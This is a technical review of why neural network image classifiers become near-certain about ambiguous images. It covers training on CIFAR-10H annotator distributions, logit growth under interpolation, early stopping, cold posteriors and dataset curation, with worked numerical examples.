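Peterson and colleagues start from the premise that training should achieve a low loss on future labels, not just the recorded ones. For any image, the expected loss on a future label is the cross-entropy between the annotator distribution and the network's prediction. Training on the voted label minimises a different loss, which counts only the winning class. The two losses are equal only if every annotator would choose that class. Because people disagree about some images, Peterson and colleagues propose training on the annotator distribution, or on labels sampled from it.

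To test this, they trained eight types of convolutional network, including VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and Shake-Shake, on CIFAR-10H. They divided the 10,000 images into ten parts and trained each type of network ten times, leaving out a different part each time, so every network learned from 9,000 images. The control networks were trained on the same images with their ordinary labels. Because the votes were for CIFAR-10's test images, they could use the 50,000 training images as a test set.

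On those 50,000 images, training on annotator distributions raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and lowered cross-entropy from 0.7 to 0.5 nats. The cross-entropy was computed against the recorded labels, so the gain does not come simply from matching the annotators. Networks trained on one-hot targets were much more confident in their wrong predictions, which raised their loss, but only slightly more confident in their correct ones.

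The gains grew as the test images became less like the training images. The most distant test set, ImageNet-Far, contains related but different classes, such as ibex and gazelle in place of deer, and zebra in place of horse. Average accuracy on it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%, and cross-entropy fell from 2.9 to 1.8 nats. Accuracy improved for every network on every test set. On held-out CIFAR-10H images, the networks also did about 5 percentage points better on a measure based on the second most likely class, which the recorded label does not identify.

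Soft labels of any kind might have had the same effect. To check, Peterson and colleagues first trained the eight networks on the usual 50,000 images, then continued training on 9,000 CIFAR-10H images with different targets. One control was mixup, which blends pairs of images and their one-hot targets in the same proportions. Another used class-level soft labels, which give every image in a class the average annotator distribution for that class. The table gives results in nats, averaged over the eight networks. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of new photographs that other researchers collected to resemble CIFAR-10.

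| Target in the further training | Against annotators, CIFAR-10H | Against recorded labels, CIFAR-10 | Against recorded labels, CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Recorded label | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Mixup | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Class-level soft label | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Annotator distribution | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| New draw from it every epoch | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.37 |

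As expected, networks trained on annotators' votes predict those votes best. Training on class-level soft labels instead of recorded labels gives about two thirds of the total improvement against annotators, from 0.53 to 0.39. Much of the benefit therefore comes from knowing which classes people confuse, for example that they sometimes mistake cats for dogs. The last third, from 0.39 to 0.31, comes from the distributions for individual images, which show which cats people mistake for dogs.

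On CIFAR-10 itself, networks trained further on annotator distributions had a slightly higher loss against the recorded labels than networks trained further on the recorded labels. The networks had already been trained on 50,000 images and made few mistakes, so lower confidence added slightly more loss on the images they classified correctly than it removed on the ones they got wrong. On the harder CIFAR-10.1 images, further training on annotator distributions gave the lower loss.

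### Do the votes only correct wrong labels?

Replacing an image's recorded label with 50 votes softens the target, but it can also correct a wrong label, and that correction alone could make the network more accurate. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, raise this objection to the comparison with recorded labels in earlier studies, including the one by Peterson and colleagues.

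The targets in the class-level control depend only on an image's recorded class, so they cannot correct the label of any particular image. Training on them still greatly improved the match with annotators, so that improvement did not come from correcting individual labels. But the control doesn't show whether the gains in accuracy come from correction or softness. Separating the two requires training one model on the voted label and another on the annotator distribution from the same votes, because these targets have the same top class and differ only in softness.

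Pavlovic and colleagues did this with two sets of digits, one with 2,131 training images from MNIST and the other with 1,738 from Ambiguous-MNIST. The images in Ambiguous-MNIST are pairs of digits blended by a neural network, and their labels come from a classifier trained on MNIST. Both sets were chosen to include many hard images, so the amount of disagreement in them is not typical of either dataset.

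About six annotators judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. In the main version of the soft labels, an "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes". The votes changed the majority label of about 3% of the MNIST images and about 33% of the Ambiguous-MNIST images. Annotators agreed completely on 60% of the MNIST images but 19% of the Ambiguous-MNIST images. Pavlovic and colleagues reported results separately for the images with complete agreement and for the rest.

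The experiment used three small networks: one with a single hidden layer, one with two, and LeNet, an early convolutional network. Each was trained separately on the original labels, the new voted labels and the annotator distributions, with six runs for each. The next table shows the gain in test accuracy from replacing the original labels with voted labels, and the further gain from replacing those with annotator distributions. Each entry is the range across the three networks in percentage points, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches the new majority label.

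| Test images | Gain from relabelling | Gain from softness |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undisputed | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| MNIST, disputed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, undisputed | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, disputed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

The objection holds for Ambiguous-MNIST, where new labels alone raised accuracy on undisputed images by 9 to 15 points. People all gave these images the same label, but it often differed from the original label, which a classifier had supplied. On MNIST, where the original labels were mostly correct, relabelling did little, and nearly all the gain came from making the labels soft. Many of the MNIST gains were small compared with the variation between runs, though on disputed images they were statistically significant for the two stronger networks.

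The effect on uncertainty was larger. The following figures are the KL divergence between the annotator distribution and LeNet's predictions, in nats.

| Test images | Original labels | Voted labels | Annotator distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, undisputed | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| MNIST, disputed | 2.21 | 1.66 | 0.67 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, undisputed | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Ambiguous-MNIST, disputed | 1.61 | 0.91 | 0.48 |

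For LeNet, the softness of the labels made almost no difference on images people agreed about but a large difference on disputed ones, as the single-label view predicts. The two simpler networks also improved on undisputed Ambiguous-MNIST images. But on disputed images, relabelling accounts for about a third of the total fall in KL divergence on MNIST and more than 60% on Ambiguous-MNIST. Comparing annotator distributions with the original labels would have made the whole fall look like an effect of softness.

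The division is less clear for Ambiguous-MNIST because its original targets were already soft probabilities from a classifier. Replacing them with voted labels both corrected the top class and removed the softness. The original targets' poor results also suggest that soft labels help only if their uncertainty matches the images' actual ambiguity.

Confidence late in training shows the same pattern. On disputed MNIST images, LeNet gave the label an average probability of 0.96 when trained on voted labels and 0.79 when trained on annotator distributions. On undisputed images, the averages were 0.99 and 0.96.

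Pavlovic and colleagues chose small networks to prevent them from memorising the training set, and stopped training early for the accuracy and KL results. The certainty that needs explaining occurs in large networks that fit every label, so the study leaves out what may be the most important condition. Its images are digits on a plain background, without the clutter and hidden objects of real photographs, and Pavlovic and colleagues warn against applying the results to natural images. Six votes per image also give only a rough estimate of the annotator distribution.

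Two experiments on CIFAR-10H make the same comparison with photographs. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) selected 1,103 images to cover the range from annotator agreement to strong disagreement. They trained a small classifier on features from DINOv2, a vision network whose weights they left unchanged. Voted labels and annotator distributions gave nearly the same accuracy, 78.5% and 78.1%. Switching from voted labels to annotator distributions lowered the KL divergence from the annotators' votes from 0.60 to 0.41 nats, and raised the correlation between the classifier's predictive entropy and the entropy of the votes from 0.35 to 0.49.

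Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's ResNet-18, trained from scratch on all the pixels, gave a similar result. Training on annotator distributions instead of voted labels reduced its KL divergence from annotators from 0.57 to 0.36 nats and raised its accuracy from 85.7% to 86.9%. So the better match with human uncertainty does not depend on correcting labels. The evidence that soft labels also improve accuracy on photographs is weaker.

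Even the networks trained on voted labels made somewhat less confident predictions for images that people disagreed about, although each training target gave full probability to one label. Voting removes the disagreement about each image, but similar images can still receive different labels, and a network that generalizes across them can learn from that variation.

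## The view that fitting the training set completely is to blame

Other researchers blame interpolation, which means fitting every training label until the loss approaches zero. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, it can always lower the loss further by becoming more confident, so training pushes the probability of each image's label towards 1, even when the image is ambiguous. This explains why the certainty is so extreme, and there is good evidence that predictions are closer to the true label probabilities earlier in training. But the explanation depends on one-hot targets, and models that cannot fit their training data are also slightly overconfident on new images, so interpolation is not the only cause.

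### Why the loss has no minimum

The loss on an image depends only on the gaps between the logit of the recorded label and the logits of the other classes. If gⱼ is the gap to class j, the loss is

ln(1 + Σⱼ exp(−gⱼ))

where the sum runs over every class except the recorded one. On a correctly classified image, every gap is positive. Doubling all the logits doubles the gaps, which makes every term in the sum smaller and lowers the loss. Doubling them again lowers it further. If the network classifies the whole training set correctly, this is true of every image at once, so no finite logits give the lowest possible loss. With two classes, the figures are:

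| Logit gap | Probability of the recorded label | Loss (nats) | Predictive entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

A single misclassified training image changes this. Suppose a network has a gap of 5 on 99 training images and a gap of −5 on one image that it gets wrong. Larger logits would lower the loss on the 99 but raise it on the other one. The total loss is lowest when the gaps shrink to ln 99, or about 4.6, which gives a confidence of 0.99, equal to the share of images the network classifies correctly. Training errors therefore limit confidence, and a network that makes none loses this limit. Temperature scaling restores it by choosing the scale of the logits on held-out images, where some errors nearly always remain.

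The argument also depends on one-hot targets. With soft labels, the loss is lowest at a finite gap between logits, so a network could fit them perfectly without becoming certain of any label.

### How quickly confidence grows

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what gradient descent does when the loss has no minimum. Their main theorem is about linear models, whose logits are weighted sums of the input features. It assumes that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. With two classes, no regularisation and a small enough fixed learning rate, the weights after t steps are

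w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder

Here ŵ is the weight vector with the smallest norm that gives every training example a gap of at least 1. The remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. The weights therefore grow like log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. Soudry and colleagues prove the same logarithmic growth for cross-entropy with more than two classes.

A single example shows where the logarithm comes from. When the gap g is large, the slope of the loss with respect to g is about −e^(−g), so each step increases g by an amount proportional to e^(−g), and e^g grows at a constant rate. After t steps, the gap is therefore roughly ln t, and the loss, which is close to e^(−g), is roughly 1/t. Reaching a gap of 10 takes about e⁵, or 148, times as many steps as reaching a gap of 5.

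As the gaps grow, the probability approaches 1 for every image, but the classifier stays more certain of images far from the boundary between the classes than of those near it. An image whose gap under ŵ is 2 instead of 1 will have a gap of about 2 ln t instead of ln t.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs without regularisation. The table gives their results at four points.

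| Epoch | Size of the weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.9% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The weights grew by 6.7 over the first eightfold increase in training time and by 7.2 over the next tenfold increase, which is close to logarithmic growth. The theorem does not strictly cover this network, because Soudry and colleagues prove it for deep networks only when training changes a single layer and the hidden units have stopped switching on and off.

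Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. They trained small networks without weight decay, mainly on addition modulo 113. After the networks reached 100% training accuracy, the updates closely followed a direction that scales up the logits without changing the predicted classes. The logits stopped growing only when the computer ran out of precision. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 0.0000001 to 1 gives exactly 1, so with two classes a logit gap of about 16 makes the computed loss exactly zero. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) points out that higher precision only postpones this, because the logits keep growing.

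Modular addition has no ambiguous examples, so those experiments establish the mechanism but not its effect on images. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, Hedges (2025) tested a remedy from the same work on CIFAR-10, using labels for only 10% of the data. The method removes the part of each update that only scales the weights. The resulting networks were as accurate as those trained normally but had higher predictive entropy and lower test loss. At least some of the usual confidence therefore comes from scaling that does not improve accuracy.

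### A hundred similar images

Logit growth explains what happens after a network has fitted every label, but a network can do that only if it can tell apart similar images with different labels. Suppose a training set has 100 nearly identical images, 70 labeled cat and 30 labeled dog. A model that cannot distinguish them does best by predicting the label frequencies, 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, which gives an average loss of 0.61 nats.

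At that point, each of the 70 cat labels pushes the shared logit gap towards cat with a strength of 0.3, and each of the 30 dog labels pushes it towards dog with a strength of 0.7. Both sides add up to 21 and cancel out, so more training would not make the model more confident.

A model that can memorise each image has no such balance, so its training loss goes to zero. If these labels were random draws from a 70/30 distribution, the memorised predictions would forecast further draws poorly. A model that assigned a probability of 0.999 to each recorded label would have an average loss of 2.90 nats on a fresh set of labels for the same images, nearly five times that of the model that could not tell the images apart.

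Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, ran an experiment much like this example. They sorted CIFAR-10 into animals and objects, changed the training label of 30% of the cats to "object", and trained a large residual network until it made no training errors. The network then classified about 30% of the cats in the test set as objects, while other animals were largely unaffected. Its decisions resembled random draws from the label distribution. A network that had learned the probabilities and picked the more likely class would have classified nearly all of the cats as animals.

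The uncertainty therefore remained as a mixture of answers across similar test images, though it was absent from the fit to any single training image. This mixture lowers accuracy. On images with a true 70/30 split, always choosing the likelier class matches a fresh label 70% of the time, while drawing the answer at random from the same split matches it only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Nakkiran and Bansal looked only at the predicted classes, so their results do not show how confident the network was in each one.

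### Certainty about random labels

If interpolation causes certainty, a network should become certain even when its labels contain no information at all. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, tested this on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They trained 20 convolutional networks in each of three conditions:

- The true-label condition used the ordinary images and labels.
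- The random-label condition kept the images but gave each one a label chosen at random from the ten classes.
- The random-pixel condition kept the labels but replaced the images with random pixels.

The 20 networks in each condition differed only in their starting weights. Training lasted at most 100 epochs and could end sooner if the networks met a strict set of criteria, including an average predictive entropy on the training images of at most 0.0023 nats, a thousandth of the maximum possible entropy.

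Predictive entropy on the training images approached zero in all three conditions, meaning the networks were nearly certain of their predictions. In the random-label and random-pixel conditions, however, the image contains no information about the label, so the true uncertainty is the full 2.30 nats. Certainty on training images is therefore not evidence that the images are clear.

Attri and Guth also measured how much the 20 networks disagreed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If one network is certain of cat and another is certain of dog, each prediction has zero entropy, but their average is an even split with an entropy of 0.69 nats, so the divergence is 0.69 nats.

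In every condition, the networks ended up agreeing almost perfectly on training images because they had all fit the same labels. On test images, networks trained on true labels mostly agreed. Those trained on random labels grew more confident on test images as training went on, but they also disagreed more about the answer, and their accuracy stayed near chance. With random pixels, the networks' predictions differed about as much as random guesses would.

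A single network's predictive entropy can be low on new images even when its training provides no information about them. Comparing several networks reveals only the part of the missing uncertainty that depends on their starting weights. If every network learns to label the same ambiguous image a cat, their agreement isn't evidence that people would agree.

### What stopping early can recover

Random labels are an extreme case. For labels that are informative but noisy, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved that the moment at which training ends can decide whether a model learns the true probabilities. Their theorem has four main assumptions:

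- There are two classes, and the input features follow a normal distribution.
- The label of each example is a random draw from a logistic model with true weights w*, so the model being trained has the right form.
- The labels are noisy enough that even the best possible classifier makes a substantial share of errors.
- The features vary in at least as many independent directions as there are training examples.

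The last assumption makes the training set linearly separable with certainty, however noisy its labels are. Gradient descent starts from zero weights and uses a small fixed learning rate. Wu and colleagues measure calibration error as

C(w) = E[(p(w; x) − P(y = 1 | x))²]

where p(w; x) is the model's probability for class 1 and P(y = 1 | x) is the true one. This is a stricter test than the expected calibration error, because it compares the probabilities on every input separately. In the earlier example of 60 clear images and 40 toss-ups, a model with a confidence of 0.8 on every image has an expected calibration error of zero, but C is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06.

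The first half of the result is that there is a stopping time for gradient descent at which the expected loss on new examples approaches its lowest possible value as the training set grows, and C approaches zero. The second half is that if gradient descent runs forever on a given training set, C stays above a positive constant and the expected loss on new examples goes to infinity.

The second half follows from logit growth. As the weights grow in a fixed direction, the model's probability goes to 0 or 1 on almost every new input. If the true probability is 0.7, the squared error approaches 0.09 when the model picks the more likely class and 0.49 when it picks the other. Further training does not reduce this error.

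This is the clearest theoretical case for blaming interpolation, because the loss and the labels are the same in both halves. Each example has only one sampled label, yet the model still learns the right probabilities if training stops in time, so single labels alone are not enough to cause the certainty.

However, the stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights w*, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem guarantees only that a good stopping time exists. The theorem also applies only to linear models with randomly drawn labels. If the labels are decided by vote instead, stopping early could at best recover the probability that a class wins the vote, not the annotator distribution.

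Weight decay, like early stopping, keeps the weights from growing. Wu and colleagues show that when the penalty strength is matched to the training time, the sizes of the weights from the two methods differ by a factor of between 0.585 and 3.415, and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees. But a weak penalty still allows near-certainty. For a single example with two classes, where g is the gap between the logits, adding 0.0005 × g² to the loss moves the minimum from infinity to g ≈ 5.2, which still gives a probability of 0.995.

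### Predictions that pass near the true probabilities

Real networks also seem to pass close to the true probabilities on their way to certainty. In *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022) tracked the predictions for individual training examples throughout training. They began with artificial data in three classes, for which they could calculate the true probabilities. At the point of best validation accuracy, most predictions were close to these probabilities. By the end of training, nearly all of them matched the one-hot targets.

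When an example's recorded label was also by far the most probable one, the prediction moved straight to it. If the label matched the true probabilities poorly, the prediction first moved towards those probabilities and then turned towards the label, a path that Ren and colleagues call a "zig-zag".

One explanation is that two forces act on each prediction. The example's own label pulls the prediction toward that label, while training on similar examples pulls it toward the true probabilities, which their labels reflect on average. Early on, the network fits almost none of the examples, so the similar ones together pull strongly. As the network fits them, their pull fades and the example's own label takes over.

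The hundred similar images can illustrate this. Suppose that training on any one of them moves the logit gap of each of the others 90% as far as its own, and consider an image with the label dog. While the network still gives 0.5 to each class on every image, the other 99 images push this one towards cat with a combined strength of

0.9 × (70 × 0.5 − 29 × 0.5) = 18.45

Its own label pushes it towards dog with a strength of only 0.5, so the prediction moves quickly towards cat. Once the network gives cat a probability of 0.7 on every image, the combined push from the others is

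0.9 × (70 × 0.3 − 29 × 0.7) = 0.63

and the image's own label pushes back with 0.7. The difference of 0.07 is small, but it now points towards dog, so the prediction slowly turns round. The fast approach and slow departure leave a long period in which the prediction is nearly right.

Ren and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that its predictions for hard images fluctuated too much to show a clear path, but a moving average of the predictions showed the same zig-zag. They then changed the labels of 1,000 of the 50,000 training images to wrong classes and counted how often the network's top prediction for those images was the original label. It was about 10% at the start, as expected from guessing, and around 70% when they would normally stop early. By the end of training it was zero, because the network had memorised all 1,000 wrong labels. The moving average recovered the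 original label for more than 80% of the images.

Recovering the right class for a clear image with a wrong label is easier than recovering a 60/30/10 split for an ambiguous image. Ren and colleagues also trained on the CIFAR-10H images with one-hot labels and compared the predictions with the annotators' votes. Before the network overfitted, the moving average was slightly closer to the votes than the raw predictions were, and the difference was larger on the hardest images. This result supports the same account, but more weakly than the artificial data does, because the votes are only an estimate of the true probabilities.

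### Why test loss can rise while test error falls

Even if stopping early gives better probabilities, developers train for longer because accuracy often keeps improving. In 2017, Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100 and lowered the learning rate at epoch 250. Test loss and test error both dropped immediately. During the rest of training, the test loss went back up while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network gained accuracy "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities".

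For example, suppose a network first classifies 71 of 100 test images correctly, giving the correct class a probability of 0.8 on those images and 0.1 on the other 29. Its average loss is 0.83 nats. Later it classifies 73 correctly, giving the correct class a probability of 0.99 on those images and 0.01 on the other 27. It makes fewer errors, but its average loss rises to 1.25 nats because each remaining error adds twice as much to the total loss.

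Soudry and colleagues' theorem predicts this pattern. If the final boundary between the classes puts even one validation example on the wrong side, the loss on that example grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps. They therefore advise developers to use validation error, rather than validation loss, to decide when to stop training. This is sensible for accuracy, but it favours networks whose probabilities have become too extreme.

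Longer training does not always improve accuracy. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, both the loss and the error on new data grew once the model fit the training set completely. The simulated labels were much noisier than CIFAR-10's, which probably explains the different result, because memorising labels does more harm when many of them are not the most likely label for their example.

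Guo and colleagues also found that calibration worsened as they made networks deeper or wider, and improved as they increased weight decay, even well past the point where accuracy peaked. These results fit the view that large, lightly regularised networks become overconfident by fitting their training labels too closely. But Guo and colleagues said they could not claim causality, since depth and width affect more than a network's ability to fit its training set.

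Growing logits can reduce calibration error on a training set that a network has fitted completely. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that increasingly extreme confidence "does not by itself imply poorer calibration", because calibration depends on whether the predictions are right. On a completely fitted training set, every prediction matches its recorded label. Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) prove in *Too Sharp, Too Sure* that the expected calibration error on such a set lies between Q/K and (K − 1)Q, where K is the number of classes and Q is the average of e^(−m). Here m is the gap between the logit of the recorded label and the next highest logit. As the gaps grow, Q and the calibration error both go to zero.

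A classifier that is well calibrated on its training images may not be on test images, where some of its predictions are wrong. Morosini and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of updates in different directions, and found especially large gaps on the training images. The calibration error fell to nearly zero on the training set but remained high on the test set. A developer who checked calibration only on the training images would find nothing wrong, even if many of those images were ambiguous.

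### Overconfidence without interpolation

An objection to this view is that models can be overconfident without fitting their training data completely. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved this for logistic regression with two classes. As in the early-stopping theorem, the features are normally distributed and the labels are random draws from a logistic model. But here the number of examples, n, is much larger than the number of parameters, d. The data are not separable, so the loss has a finite minimum, and the model that reaches it is still overconfident. Whenever it gives a class a probability p above 0.5, the true frequency is lower by about

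C × d/n

where C is a positive number that depends on p. The result holds in the limit where n and d both grow and their ratio stays fixed at a small value.

The cause is estimation error. The fitted weights differ from the true ones in length and direction, so the true logit is on average closer to zero than the fitted logit. For example, if the true logit averages 90% of the fitted logit, a prediction of 0.90 (a logit of 2.20) corresponds to an average true logit of 1.98, or a probability of 0.88. Random variation around that average lowers the true frequency a little more.

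Bai and colleagues confirmed the result in simulations with 100 parameters and between 400 and 10,000 examples. They also ran logistic regression on the pixels of 25,000 CIFAR-10 images from five classes, and the model was overconfident on test images. It was still overconfident when they replaced the labels with random draws from the fitted model, so the overconfidence was not simply due to a linear model being wrong for the data. They also constructed a different output function for which the model is slightly underconfident at probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51, which shows that overconfidence is not inevitable.

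Their result means that interpolation cannot be the only cause of overconfidence on new images, but it does much less to explain near-certainty. The excess confidence is proportional to d/n, so it shrinks as the training set grows. With many examples per parameter, an image with a true probability of 0.7 might get a prediction slightly above 0.7, but not 0.999. Bai and colleagues note that when the data are separable, gradient descent drives the weights towards infinity and the outputs close to 0 or 1.

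Overconfidence does not simply grow with the number of parameters either. In a theoretical model, *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) found a peak in the calibration curves around the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough parameters to fit every label. The peak disappeared after temperature scaling, which suggests that much of the problem there came from the overall size of the logits. A single temperature can correct that size, but it cannot undo the memorisation of individual labels. In the example of 100 similar images, it would soften the 70 cat and 30 dog predictions equally, and dog would still be the predicted class for 30 of the images.

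## The view that certainty on training images does little harm

Near-certainty on training images may be mostly harmless. The makers of CIFAR-10 chose clear photographs, so most of the labels deserve high confidence. Nobody needs a classifier to predict labels the dataset already stores, and many recent networks are well calibrated, or even underconfident, on new images. Where one network is too certain, comparing its predictions with those of other networks can reveal some of the uncertainty it misses. This argument is good for the average image but much weaker for the few images whose labels people disagree on, because a network can be far too confident about those and still have a low calibration error.

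### How CIFAR-10's makers chose the images

CIFAR-10's labellers did not pick one of ten classes for each image. Every image came with the search term that had found it on the web. Krizhevsky's team gave each student one class and asked the student to go through the images found with that term, or with a more specific one such as "cargo ship", and reject those that did not belong. An image could stay if it met these conditions:

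- People would be likely to name the class if someone asked them what the picture showed.
- The image looked like a photograph, not a line drawing.
- It showed only one prominent object of the class.
- The object's identity was clear, even if something partly hid it or the viewpoint was unusual.

The team told students in the instruction sheet that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly rejecting one. It paid them by the hour, so they had no reason to rush, and then checked every label itself.

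These rules must have removed many ambiguous images, but some could still get through. If 60% of people would call a blurry animal a cat and 30% a dog, "cat" is still a likely answer. The student also knew the suggested class in advance, which makes it easier to see a cat. Andrej Karpathy later classified 400 of the images and matched about 94% of the recorded labels, as he describes in *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10*. He blamed the rest on images that were "really unfair". One person's mistakes can also come from carelessness, so his error rate is only a rough sign of how many ambiguous images remain.

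### Keeping only the images that people agree on

The strongest theoretical argument that careful selection justifies high confidence comes from research on Bayesian neural networks. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, whereas a Bayesian network averages the predictions of many sets, each counted in proportion to its prior probability times its likelihood. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the network assigns to the recorded labels with those weights, so its logarithm is minus the total cross-entropy loss.

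If the model's assumptions are right, this average should give the best possible predictions. In practice, predictions improve when researchers sharpen the distribution over weights into a "cold posterior" by raising it to the power 1/T, with T below 1. This T changes how much each set of weights counts, unlike the T in temperature scaling, which divides the logits.

Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, explains the improvement by the way people build datasets. In this model, S annotators label each image independently, and the image enters the dataset only if they all choose the same class. If one annotator chooses class y with probability p(y|x), all S of them choose it with probability

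p(y|x)^S

The loss on an image that enters the dataset is then −S ln p(y|x), which is S times the usual loss. This has the same effect as a temperature of 1/S on the likelihood.

Three annotators would all agree on the 60/30/10 image 24% of the time (0.216 + 0.027 + 0.001), and seven would all agree 3% of the time. On an image that 99% of people would call a cat, seven annotators would all agree 93% of the time. If one image in ten was as ambiguous as the first and the rest were as clear as the second, keeping only the images on which all seven annotators agreed would leave a dataset in which about one image in 300 was ambiguous.

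Selection also changes the labels of the ambiguous images that remain. When three annotators agree on a 60/30/10 image, the label is cat 89% of the time, and with seven it is cat 99% of the time. Aitchison notes that if the test images went through the same selection, the right prediction for class y is

p(y|x)^S / Σₖ p(k|x)^S

which amounts to multiplying all the logits by S. For an image that nobody selected and one person labelled, the right prediction is still 60/30/10. High confidence can therefore be correct on a benchmark and wrong on photographs from elsewhere.

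Aitchison tested the theory on two sets of images from Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers voted on each galaxy. One set had 12,500 galaxies chosen at random, and the other had the 12,500 on which volunteers agreed most. Lowering the temperature cut a ResNet-18's test loss and test error by about two thirds on the high-agreement galaxies, but by only about 20% on the random ones. On CIFAR-10, replacing some labels with noise removed the benefit of a low temperature and eventually reversed it.

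In a third test, on CIFAR-10H, a low temperature helped a great deal when the network learned from the recorded labels, and much less when it learned from all of the roughly 50 votes per image. Aitchison points out that 50 votes make the likelihood 50 times stronger, much as a low temperature does. But the votes also record how much people disagreed about each image, so this result supports collecting more votes at least as much as it supports making the network certain.

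Aitchison says the model is a simplification. It assumes S independent annotators, but for CIFAR-10 a student accepted or rejected each suggested label and the team then checked it. Aitchison also warns that cold posteriors may partly compensate for inaccurate sampling of the weights or for other wrong assumptions.

It is also unclear how much the theory applies to ordinary training. Without weight decay, multiplying the loss by S does not move its minimum, because with one-hot targets the loss already keeps falling as confidence grows. With weight decay, the multiplication has a small effect. In the earlier example of a single image with a penalty of 0.0005 × g², setting S to 10 would raise the probability of the recorded label from 0.995 to 0.9993.

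### Do Bayesian classifiers assume too much label noise?

In *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* (2022), Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues state that benchmarks such as CIFAR have "essentially no aleatoric uncertainty", meaning uncertainty that comes from the data themselves. They argue that standard Bayesian classifiers assume far too much of it.

Suppose that, before anyone sees the label of an image, every possible list of class probabilities is equally plausible. Mathematically, this is like having already seen each of the C classes once. The recorded label adds one more observation, so the average probability of its class becomes

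2 / (C + 1)

That is 18% for CIFAR-10 and 2% for CIFAR-100, even though the label is known. At temperature T the label counts as 1/T observations, and the average becomes

(1 + 1/T) / (C + 1/T)

With ten classes and T = 0.001, the average is 99.1%. Kapoor and colleagues found that this temperature gave a Bayesian ResNet-18 its best accuracy on CIFAR-10. They got nearly the same accuracy without lowering the temperature when they started from a millionth of an observation per class instead of one, which makes the average 99.999%.

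These percentages leave out the prior over the network's weights, which links the predictions for different images and can make the real confidence higher or lower. Data augmentation can also lower it. If training uses K altered copies of each image, each copy carries only 1/K of the label's weight, so if the network treats the copies as unrelated images, the label has less effect than a single full observation would.

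Other researchers share the diagnosis. In *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024) nearly matched the performance of cold posteriors with a prior that favours confident predictions. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) describe the underlying belief that labelling the training images again would add little information.

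The CIFAR-10H experiments partly test this view. When Peterson and colleagues continued training networks on annotators' votes instead of the recorded labels, the networks predicted the votes much better but the recorded CIFAR-10 labels slightly worse. The votes are therefore useful mainly to someone who wants to know how people disagree, rather than only to predict the recorded class.

The Bayesian argument shows that 18% confidence is much too low for a clear picture of a cat, but not that 99.9% is right for a blurry one. Kapoor and colleagues choose one noise level for the whole training set, so their method cannot treat the two pictures differently. They also say they expect high confidence only on the training data, not on every input.

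### Confidence on new images

The next argument applies to clear and ambiguous training images alike. Their labels are already known, and a lookup table could return each one with complete certainty. A classifier is useful for images outside the training set, and a network that makes certain predictions on its training images can still make uncertain predictions on new ones.

On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, the errors in confidence can be small. *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (2020) reports an error rate of 4.18% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.25% for a standard ResNeXt network. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the network's average confidence was at most 97.1%, well short of near-certainty. But on artificially corrupted versions of the images, the error rate was 26.5% and the ECE was 13.5%.

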